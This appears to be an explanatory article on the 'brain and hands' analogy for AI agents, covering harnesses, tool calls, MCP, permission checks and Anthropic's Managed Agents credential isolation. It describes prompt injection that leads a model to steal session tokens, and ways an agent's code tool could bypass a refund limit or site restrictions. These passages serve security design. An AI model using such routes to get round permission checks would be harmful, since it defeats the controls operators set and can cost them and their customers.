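# The "brain and hands" analogy for language-model agents, and what it leaves out about control

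## What the analogy says and where it came from

Researchers, software companies and journalists commonly use the "brain and hands" analogy to explain how an AI agent works. The brain is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The hands are the tools the agent uses to do things such as look up a record, send an email or run a program. The analogy gets the basic idea across quickly. It also involves assumptions about control, which depend a good deal on which parts of the agent the writer counts as the brain.

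### The parts of an agent

A language model is a trained network that, on its own, only takes in text and produces text. *Introduction to Agents*, a guide from Google (Blount, Gulli and colleagues, 2025), points out that such a model can recount the history of the New York Yankees but cannot give the score of last night's game, because its training data ended before the game began. To get the score, the model needs other software to run a search.

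One of their worked examples is a customer-service agent. A shopper asks where order 12345 is. Ordinary software passes the question to the model with a list of tools, which are functions, programs or outside services that the agent can have run. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. In this case, it names a function that finds orders and gives the order number. The software runs the function, gets back the order record, including the carrier's tracking number, and passes the record to the model. The model then produces another tool call, this time to the carrier. The status comes back as "Out for Delivery", and the model writes the shopper a reply.

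The ordinary software in this example is the harness. It builds the model's input, reads the tool calls, checks them and has them run. Other writers call it a scaffold, a runtime or an orchestration layer. The context is all the text the harness gives the model at one step. In the shopper's case, it holds the company's instructions, the question, the tool descriptions and any results received so far. An agent is a harness running a language model in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions and the results return as new input.

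The body metaphor leaves the harness without an obvious place. Most of the disagreement between versions of the analogy comes from there.

### From expert modules to a brain

An early use of the hands half of the analogy comes from robotics. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) connected a language model to a kitchen robot and wrote that the robot could serve as the model's "hands and eyes". If someone reports a spilled drink, a language model may sensibly suggest a vacuum cleaner, even though the kitchen has none or the robot cannot use one. So they gave the robot a fixed set of skills, each with a short description, and scored each skill by multiplying two probabilities. The language model estimated how likely the skill was to be a useful next step for the request, and a separate function, trained on robot data, estimated how likely the robot was to complete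 the skill from its current position. The system then ran the skill with the highest score. With no apple in view, "pick up the apple" scored close to zero even if the language model gave it a high probability.

Ahn and colleagues tested this on 101 tasks in a real kitchen and found that including the second number nearly doubled performance. In this design, the choice of action depended on the hands as well as the brain, a feature that later users of the analogy mostly dropped.

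*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) appeared a month later and described a design with no brain, at least in the later sense. The name is short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, and is pronounced "miracle". Language models of the time had no access to current facts or to a company's private data, and they were poor at arithmetic. To address this, Karpas and colleagues, who worked at AI21 Labs, put a router in front of a set of "expert" modules. The router sends each request to the module best suited to it, which might be a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a small specialised language model. The large general-purpose language model is one more module, and the fallback when nothing else fits. The router is a specialised neural network, and the only part that needs retraining when someone adds a module.

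Their test case was the calculator. The hard part was extracting the right numbers and operation from a sentence, so they tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to do only that and left the arithmetic to the calculator. They trained the model on one-digit problems and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits, and every addition came out right. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got about 80 percent of three-digit additions and 9 percent of five-digit ones right.

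By March 2023 the general-purpose model had taken the central role. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) put ChatGPT in charge of other AI models from Hugging Face, a website where people share them, and wrote that the language model "acts as a brain". For a question such as what animal is in a photo and what the animal is doing, ChatGPT listed four jobs: caption the image, classify it, detect the objects in it, and answer a question about it. Ordinary code then made a shortlist of models for each job by keeping those of the right type and ranking them by number of downloads, because the descriptions of all the candidates would not have fitted into the context. ChatGPT picked a model from each shortlist based on the written descriptions. After the chosen models ran, ChatGPT wrote up their results for the user.

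The version that many developers know comes from a June 2023 blog post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, in which the language model "functions as the agent's brain" and planning, memory and tool use are the other components. This division fitted the systems Weng was describing, although in people the brain also handles planning and memory. An agent's long-term memory is usually a database outside the model, and in one system from the post, the language model translates a problem into a formal notation and a conventional planning program does the planning.

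Weng also described the 2022 MRKL design, but with the general-purpose language model as the router, which is not how Karpas and colleagues presented it. The mistake is understandable, since their calculator experiment did use a tuned language model, but it suggests how easily people by then saw a brain in a design that had been closer to a switchboard.

A survey from September of the same year, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gave the image a more academic form by dividing an agent into brain, perception and action. Perception corresponds to the sense organs, and action covers text output, tool use and physical movement. At the end of 2024, *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) found that most industry accounts described the language model as a central reasoning engine with planning, memory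 and tools attached to it. Sypherd and Belle thought this pattern was helpful for the most basic agents but too coarse for anyone building a robust one.

### Popular use in 2026

In early 2026 the analogy reached a much wider public through OpenClaw, a free agent program by the developer Peter Steinberger that runs on the user's own computer. Fans on social media called it "AI with hands". Deni Ellis Béchard, who tried it for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* (2026), explains that it supplies the hands for an existing model and is not a new model itself. Béchard chose Claude as the brain and connected the program to WhatsApp and Telegram. When Béchard forwarded some voice memos for transcription, the agent downloaded and installed transcription software, ran it and saved the text in a document on the desktop.

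Teachers of programming use the same analogy. In *Lesson 1* of an online course on agents, the software engineer Addy Osmani divides every agent into a model (the brain), tools (the hands) and an orchestration layer (the control loop), and compares a model without tools to a clever intern in a room with no computer. Google has extended the analogy furthest. In the guide by Blount and colleagues, the harness is the nervous system, the servers that host the agent are its body and legs, and its connections to users and other agents are its face. Blount and colleagues concede that people tend to anthropomorphise these systems for want of better words. Patlolla and Nawalgaria (2026) repeat the brain and nervous system comparisons for working programmers in *A developer's guide to production-ready AI agents*, and Google Cloud's *Core concepts of AI agents* describes the model to business readers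 as the agent's brain. Researchers also use the word. *Are You Sure?*, a security paper from February 2026, describes an "LLM brain" that plans, then selects and invokes tools.

### Where the line falls

These writers agree that the language model belongs to the brain. They do not agree on what else does.

*Scaling Managed Agents*, by the engineers Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen of Anthropic, counts the harness as part of the brain. The hands are the tools and the sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments where the agent's code runs. The log of everything that has happened in a session is separate from both. The paper describes a hosted service in which each of these can fail or change without bringing down the others, so there were good engineering reasons to divide the system this way.

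In *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Trivedy (2026) doesn't use the body analogy and instead writes "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything except the model, including tools and sandboxes. Trivedy admits that there are "many messy ways" to draw the boundary but defends this one as the cleanest. Osmani adopts the formula in *Agent Harness Engineering*, and so has taught two different ways to draw the boundary.

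| Version | Brain | Hands | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Mainly the model, plus stored memories and knowledge | No part of that name; an action module | Perception module |
| Blount and colleagues | The model | Tools | Harness as nervous system; servers as body and legs |
| Anthropic | The model and its harness | Sandboxes and tools | Session log |
| Scientific American | The model the user picks | What OpenClaw, itself a harness, supplies | None |
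| Trivedy | No part of that name; the model | No part of that name; tools belong to the harness | Harness |

The wording matters because the harness does more than pass messages. Agents need permissions, which are rules about which actions are allowed on which things, and software outside the model enforces them. Blount and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks any purchase over $100. They warn against relying on the model's judgement to enforce such rules, since an attacker can manipulate it. Instead, they put the rules in harness code that inspects each tool call before it runs, and in the tool itself, which can refuse a forbidden action even if the model requests it. In their analogy, the $100 limit sits in the nervous system or in the hands.

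In Anthropic's version of the analogy, the same limit is on the brain's side, if the harness is part of the brain. Anthropic's *Permission policies* cover tools that run on the company's servers. Depending on the policy, a call runs automatically, waits for a person's approval, or goes to the server, which evaluates it and then runs it, refuses it or asks for approval. These checks happen before the call reaches the tool. The policies don't cover tools that run in a customer's own application, so any check on those tools is up to the customer and is on the hands' side.

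OpenClaw also puts its check on the hands' side. According to its *Exec approvals*, a sandboxed agent can run a command on a real machine only if the general policy, a list of allowed commands and, where the settings require it, the user all agree. The check belongs to the machine that will run the command. The question of which side a check belongs on hardly arises for Trivedy, who treats what an agent can access as a design decision about the harness, meaning everything except the model.

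So someone who hears that "the brain decides" what an agent may buy could look for the $100 rule in the model, the harness or the shop's payment tool, depending on whose diagram they have seen. None of these designs relies on the agent's model alone to enforce such a hard limit.

### What the analogy suggests

Whichever line a writer draws, the words "brain" and "hands" bring along ideas from the human body. Four of them bear on control.

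1. **Every decision happens in the brain.** Several of the sources come close to saying this outright. Xi and colleagues assign decision-making, reasoning and planning to the brain, and Osmani, in *Lesson 2*, writes that everything else in an agent exists to support or extend what the model can do.

2. **The brain and the hands have one owner.** A person's hands belong to the same person as the brain that moves them. Applied to an agent, the image suggests that a single company or user owns the model and the tools and answers for both. Nobody quoted here argues for this. It comes with the picture.

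3. **The hands obey and report, and never give orders.** In Shen and colleagues' system the chosen models are "executors" that return results to ChatGPT. The Anthropic engineers reduce a hand to an interface: a name and an input go in, and a string of text comes out. Commands travel outward and information travels back.

4. **The brain knows what its hands touch, and can do nothing without them.** People can usually see and feel what they have picked up, so the image suggests that a model likewise has a reliable grasp of the target of each action, that is, the file, account, system or person it affects. The other half of the idea is explicit in Osmani's course, which lists "No ability to act" among the limits of a model without tools, since such a model can only generate text.

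## How a model's text becomes an action

A model without tools can still get things done if a person follows its suggestions. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, writes that the model usually lists the steps and "you become its hands", opening the calendar or sending the email yourself. In an agent, software carries out the steps instead, and the model still only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software processes the text in several steps before any action occurs, and each step can change what happens.

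### One turn of the loop

At the current step, t, the harness in a shop's customer-service agent first assembles the context, cₜ, which includes a description of each tool.

A tool description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two about what it does, and the arguments it takes. For example, *Let's build a tool-using agent*, an Educated Guesswork blog post that builds a small agent from scratch, includes a tool named `read_temperature`, with the description "Return the room temperature in degrees Celsius" and one argument, the name of a room. The code behind the tool is not in the context. In the MRKL design of 2022, adding a module meant retraining the router. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) notes that with current models, a developer can add a tool just by putting its description in the prompt. Training still helps, though.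 Anthropic publishes standard descriptions for a few common tools, such as a shell and a text editor, and reports that its models call these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

The harness has to send the whole context at every step, because the model keeps nothing from one step to the next. The first chatbot in the blog post sent only the latest message. When its author typed that their shirt was blue and then asked what colour it was, the chatbot replied that it couldn't see what they were wearing. Resending the entire conversation fixed the problem. In large systems, this means sending a lot of repeated text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, built a test environment with more than 300 tools, whose descriptions came to about 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. An average task took 11 rounds of tool calls and therefore 12 runs of the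 model, so the harness sent about 360,000 tokens of largely identical text.

From cₜ the model produces some text, yₜ. This may be a reply to the customer, a tool call, or some reasoning followed by either one. The raw form varies. A model from the French company Mistral writes a special marker and then a list of calls, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss writes out its reasoning first and then addresses a message to the function by name. Software translates both into a common format, usually JSON, a standard way of writing structured data as text. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call to pay a refund could look like this:

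```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01Xk7",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "20817",
    "amount_usd": 400
  }
}
```

The harness parses yₜ into the tool's name, n, and the arguments, x. Here n is `issue_refund`, and x is the order number and the amount. The harness distinguishes a tool call from a message by format alone, so if the model had written "I have refunded $400" as an ordinary sentence, the harness would have passed it to the customer and no money would have moved.

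Before the tool runs, the harness can apply a check, g(n, x), which takes the tool's name and arguments and returns allow, ask or deny. If it returns "ask", the harness asks a person to approve or refuse the call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has these three kinds of rule and looks for a match in the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. An instruction in the prompt can change which calls the model writes, but not which calls Claude Code permits.

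If the answer is allow, the harness has the tool run. The tool often needs a credential, such as a key that makes the payment company accept the request. This is the point at which something outside the agent changes. Li and colleagues define a tool as a function that takes the state of the environment, s, and the arguments, x, and returns a new state, s′, and an observation, o:

(s, x) → (s′, o)

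The model gets only the observation. The harness appends it to the context along with the model's own text, and the next step starts from

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + yₜ + oₜ

where the plus signs mean joining text end to end. When yₜ contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and the loop stops. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness a "versatile automatic prompt engineer", since it writes the model's next prompt each time without a person's help.

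The new state and the observation are separate outputs, and nothing in the loop guarantees that they agree. In the blog post, there was no real thermometer or heater. The thermometer tool always returned 25, and the heater tool only returned the sentence "The heat is now on". The model told the user that the room was at 25°C and that it had turned on the heat. When the author changed the heater tool to return an empty result, the model told the user that it had no access to any devices, right after calling two tools. A stronger model would probably have coped better with the empty result than this small one, but no model could tell from the number 25 alone that the thermometer didn't exist.

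### A $40 refund that becomes $400

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for a $40 refund, but the model writes the call shown above, for $400. A model generates arguments the same way it generates any other text, so it can get them wrong in an otherwise correct call. In a milder case from the blog post, the author asked for the temperature without naming a room. The model sometimes filled in "living room" and sometimes asked which room the author meant.

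If the shop's check limits each refund to $100, g returns deny and the tool doesn't run. The observation oₜ is a line of text from the harness, perhaps "Refused: refunds over $100 need a manager". Since that line is part of cₜ₊₁, the model may well write a second call, this time for $40. If the shop has set no limit, g returns allow, the tool runs with the shop's payment key, and the customer receives $400.

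The model wrote the same text both times, so no one could tell from its output alone whether the shop had lost money. The model made the mistake, but a line of code in the harness determined whether it cost the shop anything. The limit doesn't take into account what the customer is owed, so a call for $90 would have gone through in both cases and the shop would have overpaid by $50.

How people count errors also matters. Li and colleagues sort tool calls into valid calls, malformed calls, and well-formed calls that fail when the tool runs (for instance, because a user ID doesn't exist). With no limit in place, the $400 refund would be a valid call because the tool exists, the arguments have the right form and the payment succeeds. To catch mistakes like this, their benchmark also compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. It counts the required changes the agent made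 and the changes it should not have made.

### Where the loop came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the now-standard sequence of thought, action and observation. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Models that wrote out their reasoning on a question had no way to look anything up, and models that chose actions did little reasoning between them.

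Yao and colleagues start from an agent that picks each action from a set A based on its context, then enlarge the set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes the context and so can influence later actions, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. In the notation used here, thoughts and tool calls are both part of yₜ, and only the tool calls go to the check.

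For their main tests, the researchers gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a handful of worked examples that people had written as thoughts, actions and observations. They did not retrain it. For questions about facts, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and get the first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

ReAct, which adds thoughts to the actions, raised accuracy over actions alone from 58.9 to 60.9 percent on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and from 25.7 to 27.4 percent on HotpotQA, where each question draws on two or more Wikipedia passages. Reasoning with no tools did slightly better on HotpotQA, at 29.4 percent. In samples of failed answers, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the failures without tools and none of the failures with ReAct. However, reasoning errors made up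 47 percent of ReAct's failures, against 16 percent without tools, and a frequent one was repeating the same thoughts and actions.

ReAct did much better on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where it scored 34 percentage points higher than systems trained on far more examples. The reason is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could hurt the results.

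This is a serious objection to the claim that ReAct improved planning, but people still use the format. Li and colleagues used ReAct prompting for their 2026 tests. Some models now write thoughts before calls without examples in the prompt. For example, when given the blog post's heating task, gpt-oss wrote that the heat should go on because 25 is less than 40, and then wrote the call.

### The Model Context Protocol

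A harness needs separate code for every outside service it uses, unless the services agree on a format. The most widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A company that wants to offer tools to agents sets up an MCP server, and the harness contains an MCP client. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and arguments. The harness adds these to the context alongside any tools of its own. When the model writes a call, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the same n and x. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the harness appends as oₜ. The model never contacts the server and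 needs no information about the protocol. Educated Guesswork points out that if a different format replaced MCP, only the harness would have to change.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without the user picking one. There "should" also always be a person who can refuse a call, but the specification uses "should" for recommendations, so a harness that never asks anyone can still follow the protocol. Servers are required to validate the inputs they receive and control who has access.

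In the July 2026 version, a server can now respond to a call with a request for further input, such as a confirmation from the user, instead of a result. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, welcomed the change because its tools could now request confirmation from the user before running a query that would delete data. An "ask" can therefore come from the tool's side as well as from the harness.

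The same version also dropped sessions, which had let servers link one call to the next. A server that manages shopping baskets now returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` when it creates a basket, and the model has to copy it into every later call. The basket's contents stay on the server, and the identifier may be the only information about the basket in the model's context.

### Who runs the tool

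A tool's interface to the model is much the same wherever the tool runs, but where it runs matters a good deal for control because it determines whose software receives the call before anything happens.

The developer often runs the tool, as would normally happen with the shop's refund function. Anthropic says the "vast majority" of tool use on its platform involves tools that developers define and run themselves. The model's output, including the call, goes to the developer's software, which can run the call, refuse it or ask someone.

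Other tools run on the servers of the company that provides the model. Anthropic does this for web search and code execution, and OpenAI for web search, file search and its code interpreter. Much of the loop then runs on the provider's side too. One request can set off several searches, and the developer usually gets a record of them only afterwards, with the answer. A $100 limit in the developer's own code would be checked too late for such a tool. The developer can only choose whether to switch the tool on and use whatever settings the provider offers.

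With a remote MCP server, a third party runs the tool. According to OpenAI's guide to these servers, the developer supplies the server's address and, in many cases, an access token. OpenAI's software fetches the list of tools, sends the calls and puts the results into the model's context. By default it asks for the developer's approval before sharing any data with the server, but the developer can turn this off for some or all of the tools. OpenAI has not verified the server. If the tool edits a customer's calendar, the call also involves a fourth party, the customer.

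A tool can also be another agent, which in the analogy would be a hand with its own brain. OpenAI's development kit lets a developer wrap an agent as a tool, and that agent's own model chooses the steps. The first model receives only the tool's name and description and, later, its result.

### From one function to a whole computer

Tools also differ enormously in how much they can do.

| Kind of tool | What the arguments contain | What bounds the possible actions |
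|---|---|---|
| One fixed function, such as `issue_refund` | An order number and an amount | The function's code |
| Code interpreter or shell | A program or a command | The files, networks and credentials the code can reach |
| Browser or desktop control | Clicks, key presses and typed text | The sites and programs within reach, and the accounts logged in there |

A developer can read the code of a fixed function and work out everything it might do. But a shell, the text window in which programmers type commands, will run almost any program on the machine, so the argument x is itself a piece of software. Desktop control is also hard to check, because the arguments alone don't determine what an action will do. The model receives a screenshot and returns mouse and keyboard actions, and a click at a given position might close a window or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

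Agents are relying more on these general-purpose tools. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) describe a shift from JSON function calls towards models that act by writing code or controlling the screen directly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in 177,436 public MCP tools. General-purpose tools, which Stein defined as those giving access to open-ended environments such as a web browser or a whole computer, made up 14.3 percent of the tools but 45.4 percent of the downloads. Tools that change things, as opposed to reading or analysing them, rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026.

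These figures show what developers install, and Stein warns that downloads are not the same as calls. The download data covered 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and human reviewers of the general-purpose label agreed with the AI classifier only 72 percent of the time. But the gap between 14 and 45 percent is large enough that the overall pattern is probably roughly right.

Once an agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, the names of its other tools are a poor guide to what it can do. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach the Drive through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, but it could also use a browser with the user's login or a code tool with the right access tokens, neither of which has "Drive" in its name.

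Claude Code's documentation includes a similar warning about web access. A user can restrict the agent's web-fetching tool to a few approved sites, but if the shell is available, the model can write a command that uses `curl`, a common download program, to reach any address. The University of Vermont tells its users that the agent's file tools and its shell can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

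The shop's refund limit has this weakness too. Suppose the agent has three tools, `find_order`, `issue_refund` and `run_code`, and the $100 limit applies only to calls to `issue_refund`. If the code tool can connect to the payment company and read a file containing the payment key, the model could write a short program that pays out $400 directly. The harness would receive a call to `run_code`, so the refund limit would not apply. The list of tools doesn't show which files, networks and credentials the agent's code can reach, so someone would have to check those to find out what the agent can do.

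## Building agents with the model and the tools kept apart

Some engineers call parts of a system the "brain" and the "hands" and deliberately run them in separate places. A well-documented example is Managed Agents, a service Anthropic released in April 2026 to run other companies' agents on long tasks. Its engineers count the harness as part of the brain. Their first version ran the brain and hands in the same place, and its faults explain most of the later design.

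### Everything in one container

The first version ran the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container, a packaged environment that behaves much like a small computer. The advantages were that the harness could edit files directly and nobody had to design connections between the parts.

But if the container failed, the whole session was lost. Anthropic's engineers describe the container as a "pet", an old server-management term for a machine that has to be nursed back to health. They wanted "cattle", which can be replaced. When something went wrong, they could see only a stream of events from outside the container, and a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out more, someone had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held customers' data, so the engineers had practically no way to debug it.

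The harness was also designed to have everything the agent worked on in the same container as the harness. Customers who wanted an agent to use systems on a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

Perhaps the most serious fault was that code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. This allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads and the model treats it as an instruction. The text only had to get the model to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could then start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers could have narrowed the tokens' permissions, but they thought this relied on a guess about what a model couldn't do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. Instead, they put the tokens where the model's code couldn't reach them.

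### The separated version

In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and calls the sandbox like any other tool:

`execute(name, input) → string`

In the notation of the previous section, the name and input are n and x, and the string is the observation, oₜ. Any files the call changes stay in the sandbox.

If a container dies, the harness reports the failure to the model as an error. If the model tries again, `provision({resources})` sets up a new container from a standard recipe. This saves the session, but retrying can cause harm. Suppose a script in the sandbox sends a refund, and the container dies before the script's output comes back. The model receives an error and may well run the script again, which would issue a second refund unless the payment company recognises the duplicate.

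The harness is replaceable too, because the session log is stored outside it. The harness records each event with `emitEvent(id, event)`. After a crash, a new harness starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and carries on from the last event.

The log is also separate from the context. A long task can produce more text than the model accepts at once, so harnesses summarise or delete older material. It is hard to predict which details the model will need later. In Managed Agents, these changes affect only the context, and the harness can use `getEvents()` to fetch any stretch of the log again, such as the few events before a particular action.

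The engineers kept these calls few and general because they expect to keep rewriting the harness, since features that help one model can be useless to the next.

A permanent log reduces privacy. Anthropic stores the history until the customer deletes it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the hosted service therefore does not qualify for the company's zero-data-retention terms or for agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

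### How a credential reaches a service

Bhat and He (2026), in *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces*, report that many customers ask how to stop an agent from reading the file that holds their security tokens. Managed Agents addresses this by adding the token to a request only after the request has left the sandbox.

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug and needs to push the change, that is, upload it to the company's repository on GitHub. As Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* explains, the company supplies a GitHub token when it creates the session, and Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox. The push then works like this:

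1. The model writes a call to the shell tool with the command `git push`.
2. The harness sends the call to the sandbox through `execute`.
3. The Git program in the sandbox sends a request for GitHub, without the token.
4. A proxy, which is a relay on Anthropic's side, adds the token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub checks the token and accepts the change, and Git's output returns to the model as a string.

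*Managed Agents*, a developer reference for the service, is the source of this account of the proxy and states that the token is "never placed inside the container". The engineers' April post is less clear, because it describes putting the token in the sandbox's Git settings, where the agent's code might have been able to read it.

For an MCP call, such as posting a message in Slack, the credential comes from a vault, an encrypted store that usually holds one user's credentials. The company specifies the vault when it creates the session. When the model writes the call, a proxy receives it along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to find the Slack credential in the vault, then calls Slack. Neither the harness nor the model receives the credential.

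At launch, command-line programs that needed a key had no such route. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes the later solution. The sandbox holds a placeholder, which the program puts in its request as if it were the key. As the request leaves, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the request is going to a host the customer has approved.

Giving a program a placeholder instead of the real key doesn't work for every program. Some programs use the key to compute a signature, and a signature computed from the placeholder is wrong. Others exchange the key for a temporary token, which the service returns to the sandbox in readable form. The agent's code can then obtain a working credential, unless the customer makes the exchange elsewhere and stores the token in the vault.

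Other companies use much the same design. OpenAI uses a vault, a placeholder and a proxy for agents that run in its own sandboxes. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a setup for Google's managed agents in which GitHub's command-line program is given the token "dummy" and a proxy replaces it.

### Why the agents respond sooner

The separation also made the agents respond faster. Anthropic measured time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first token of its response. The median wait fell by roughly 60 percent. The 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5 percent of sessions exceed, fell by over 90 percent.

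In the first version, the model couldn't start until its container was ready. Every session had to copy the repository and start the container's software, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the harness can call the model as soon as it has fetched the waiting events from the log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that the sandbox starts while the model is already working, and that sessions that run no tools skip it. The slowest sessions presumably gained the most because they had waited for the slowest containers.

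Anthropic gives only percentages, and they measure only how soon a response starts. Whole tasks may not finish 60 percent sooner, because an agent that needs a sandbox still has to wait if one isn't ready in time. Anthropic published no comparable figures on how well the two versions resist attacks.

### Many brains, many hands

Because the harness is outside the container, Anthropic can run many agents by starting many harnesses and giving each a sandbox only if it needs one. The engineers call this "many brains".

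"Many hands" means that one model can use several sandboxes and other tools. The model has to decide where to send each piece of work, which is harder than using a single shell. The engineers had started with one container partly because earlier models couldn't manage this. As models improved, the single container became the weak point, because when it failed, the agent lost the state of everything it was working with. The engineers say a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator could handle the `execute` call, and the harness needs no information about which one does.

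The engineers add that "brains can pass hands to one another", since no hand belongs to a particular brain. The body analogy is less helpful here, because people can't lend each other their hands, while agents often share them. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a lead agent that delegates work to others in the same session. Each agent has its own conversation history, but all share one sandbox, its files and the session's vault credentials, so one agent can write a program and another can test it without copying anything.

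The customer can still limit which agent uses which MCP server. In one of Anthropic's examples, a research agent has access to GitHub and the lead agent doesn't. This limit is only partial, because the lead agent can ask the research agent to do things on GitHub. By default, the lead agent can also define new agents as it works, and these get the same tools and MCP servers as the lead.

### Sandboxes on other companies' machines

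Once the harness reached the sandbox only through a simple call, the sandbox could run outside Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that customers could run the sandbox on their own machines or with a hosting company such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. Cloudflare (2026) also used the analogy, placing the "brain" at Anthropic and the "hands" on Cloudflare's servers.

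The customer runs a program called a worker, which checks a queue at Anthropic for new sessions. When the model writes a tool call, the worker runs it locally and sends back the result. In Cloudflare's version, Anthropic notifies a program in the customer's Cloudflare account. That program gives each session a sandbox and applies the customer's rules to the session's outgoing traffic.

Anthropic announced that customers' files and repositories "don't leave" their own systems, but its *Self-hosted sandboxes* notes that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to choose its next step. If the agent opens a confidential contract, the file stays on the customer's machine, but the text the agent reads from it goes to Anthropic.

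The customer also takes over much of the security work. Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers responsible for limiting where the sandbox can connect and what its programs can do. Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox and can't know for certain that a customer's key has leaked. Customers who want the placeholder scheme have to run their own proxy, and the Git arrangement described above isn't available. A customer could therefore recreate the original fault by leaving a key on the machine where the agent's code runs.

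In November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a private test version of Claude Managed Agents that customers can run entirely in their own environment. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the harness runs there and that the credentials and session history are stored there. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that customers can choose another company's model.

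| Option | Sandbox | Harness and session log | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted sandbox, from May 2026 | Customer or its hosting company | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fully self-hosted, from November 2026 | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or another provider |

In the last case, even the two parts that Anthropic's engineers count as the brain can be in different companies' hands.

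### What the separation secures

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox improves security. An attacker who steals a token can use it from anywhere, for anything it allows, until someone cancels it. If the token stays behind a proxy, the attacker has to work through the agent while the session is running, and the session log records the agent's calls.

But the proxy doesn't check whether a request should be made. If injected text leads the model to overwrite a colleague's work on GitHub, the proxy adds the token to that push just as it would to a legitimate one. By default, the agent's built-in and MCP tools also run without anyone's approval. A read-only token would reliably stop the push, because GitHub would reject the change whatever the model wrote. The engineers were right that narrow permissions couldn't replace the separation, but agents need both.

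In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* (April 2026), the blogger hi120ki praised the isolation of credentials but found that the vault couldn't narrow what a credential allows. If a Slack token permits both reading and posting, the customer can't use the vault to restrict it to reading.

A second problem was that everyone with access to a company's workspace could use every vault in it. Bob could start a session with Alice's vault, and the agent would read and change Alice's Notion pages on Bob's instructions without Bob ever seeing her token. To prevent this, hi120ki released a program that lets users register only their own credentials and selects the vault based on who has logged in.

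The shop's refund agent, whose code tool could get around the $100 limit by reading the payment key, has a similar weakness. If the shop moves the key to a vault and leaves a placeholder in the sandbox, the agent's code can no longer read the key. But it can still send the payment company a $400 refund request containing the placeholder. The proxy will swap in the real key, and the customer will receive the $400.

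To close this gap, the shop would have to keep the payment key out of the session and run `issue_refund` in its own software, with the $100 limit built in. For services without an MCP server, *Managed Agents* recommends a similar arrangement in which the customer's application holds the credential, makes the call and returns only the result.

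## How control is divided between the model and its harness

Once the shop's own software enforces the $100 limit, nothing the model writes can raise it. Harnesses make many other decisions too, and some affect the outcome as much as anything the model writes. The analogy places every decision in the brain, so it makes the $100 limit look like an exception.

### What a harness decides

Before the shop's customer types anything, the harness has already determined which tools the model can use. If `issue_refund` isn't among them and the agent has no other way to reach the payment company, the model can apologise or recommend a refund, but it can't issue one.

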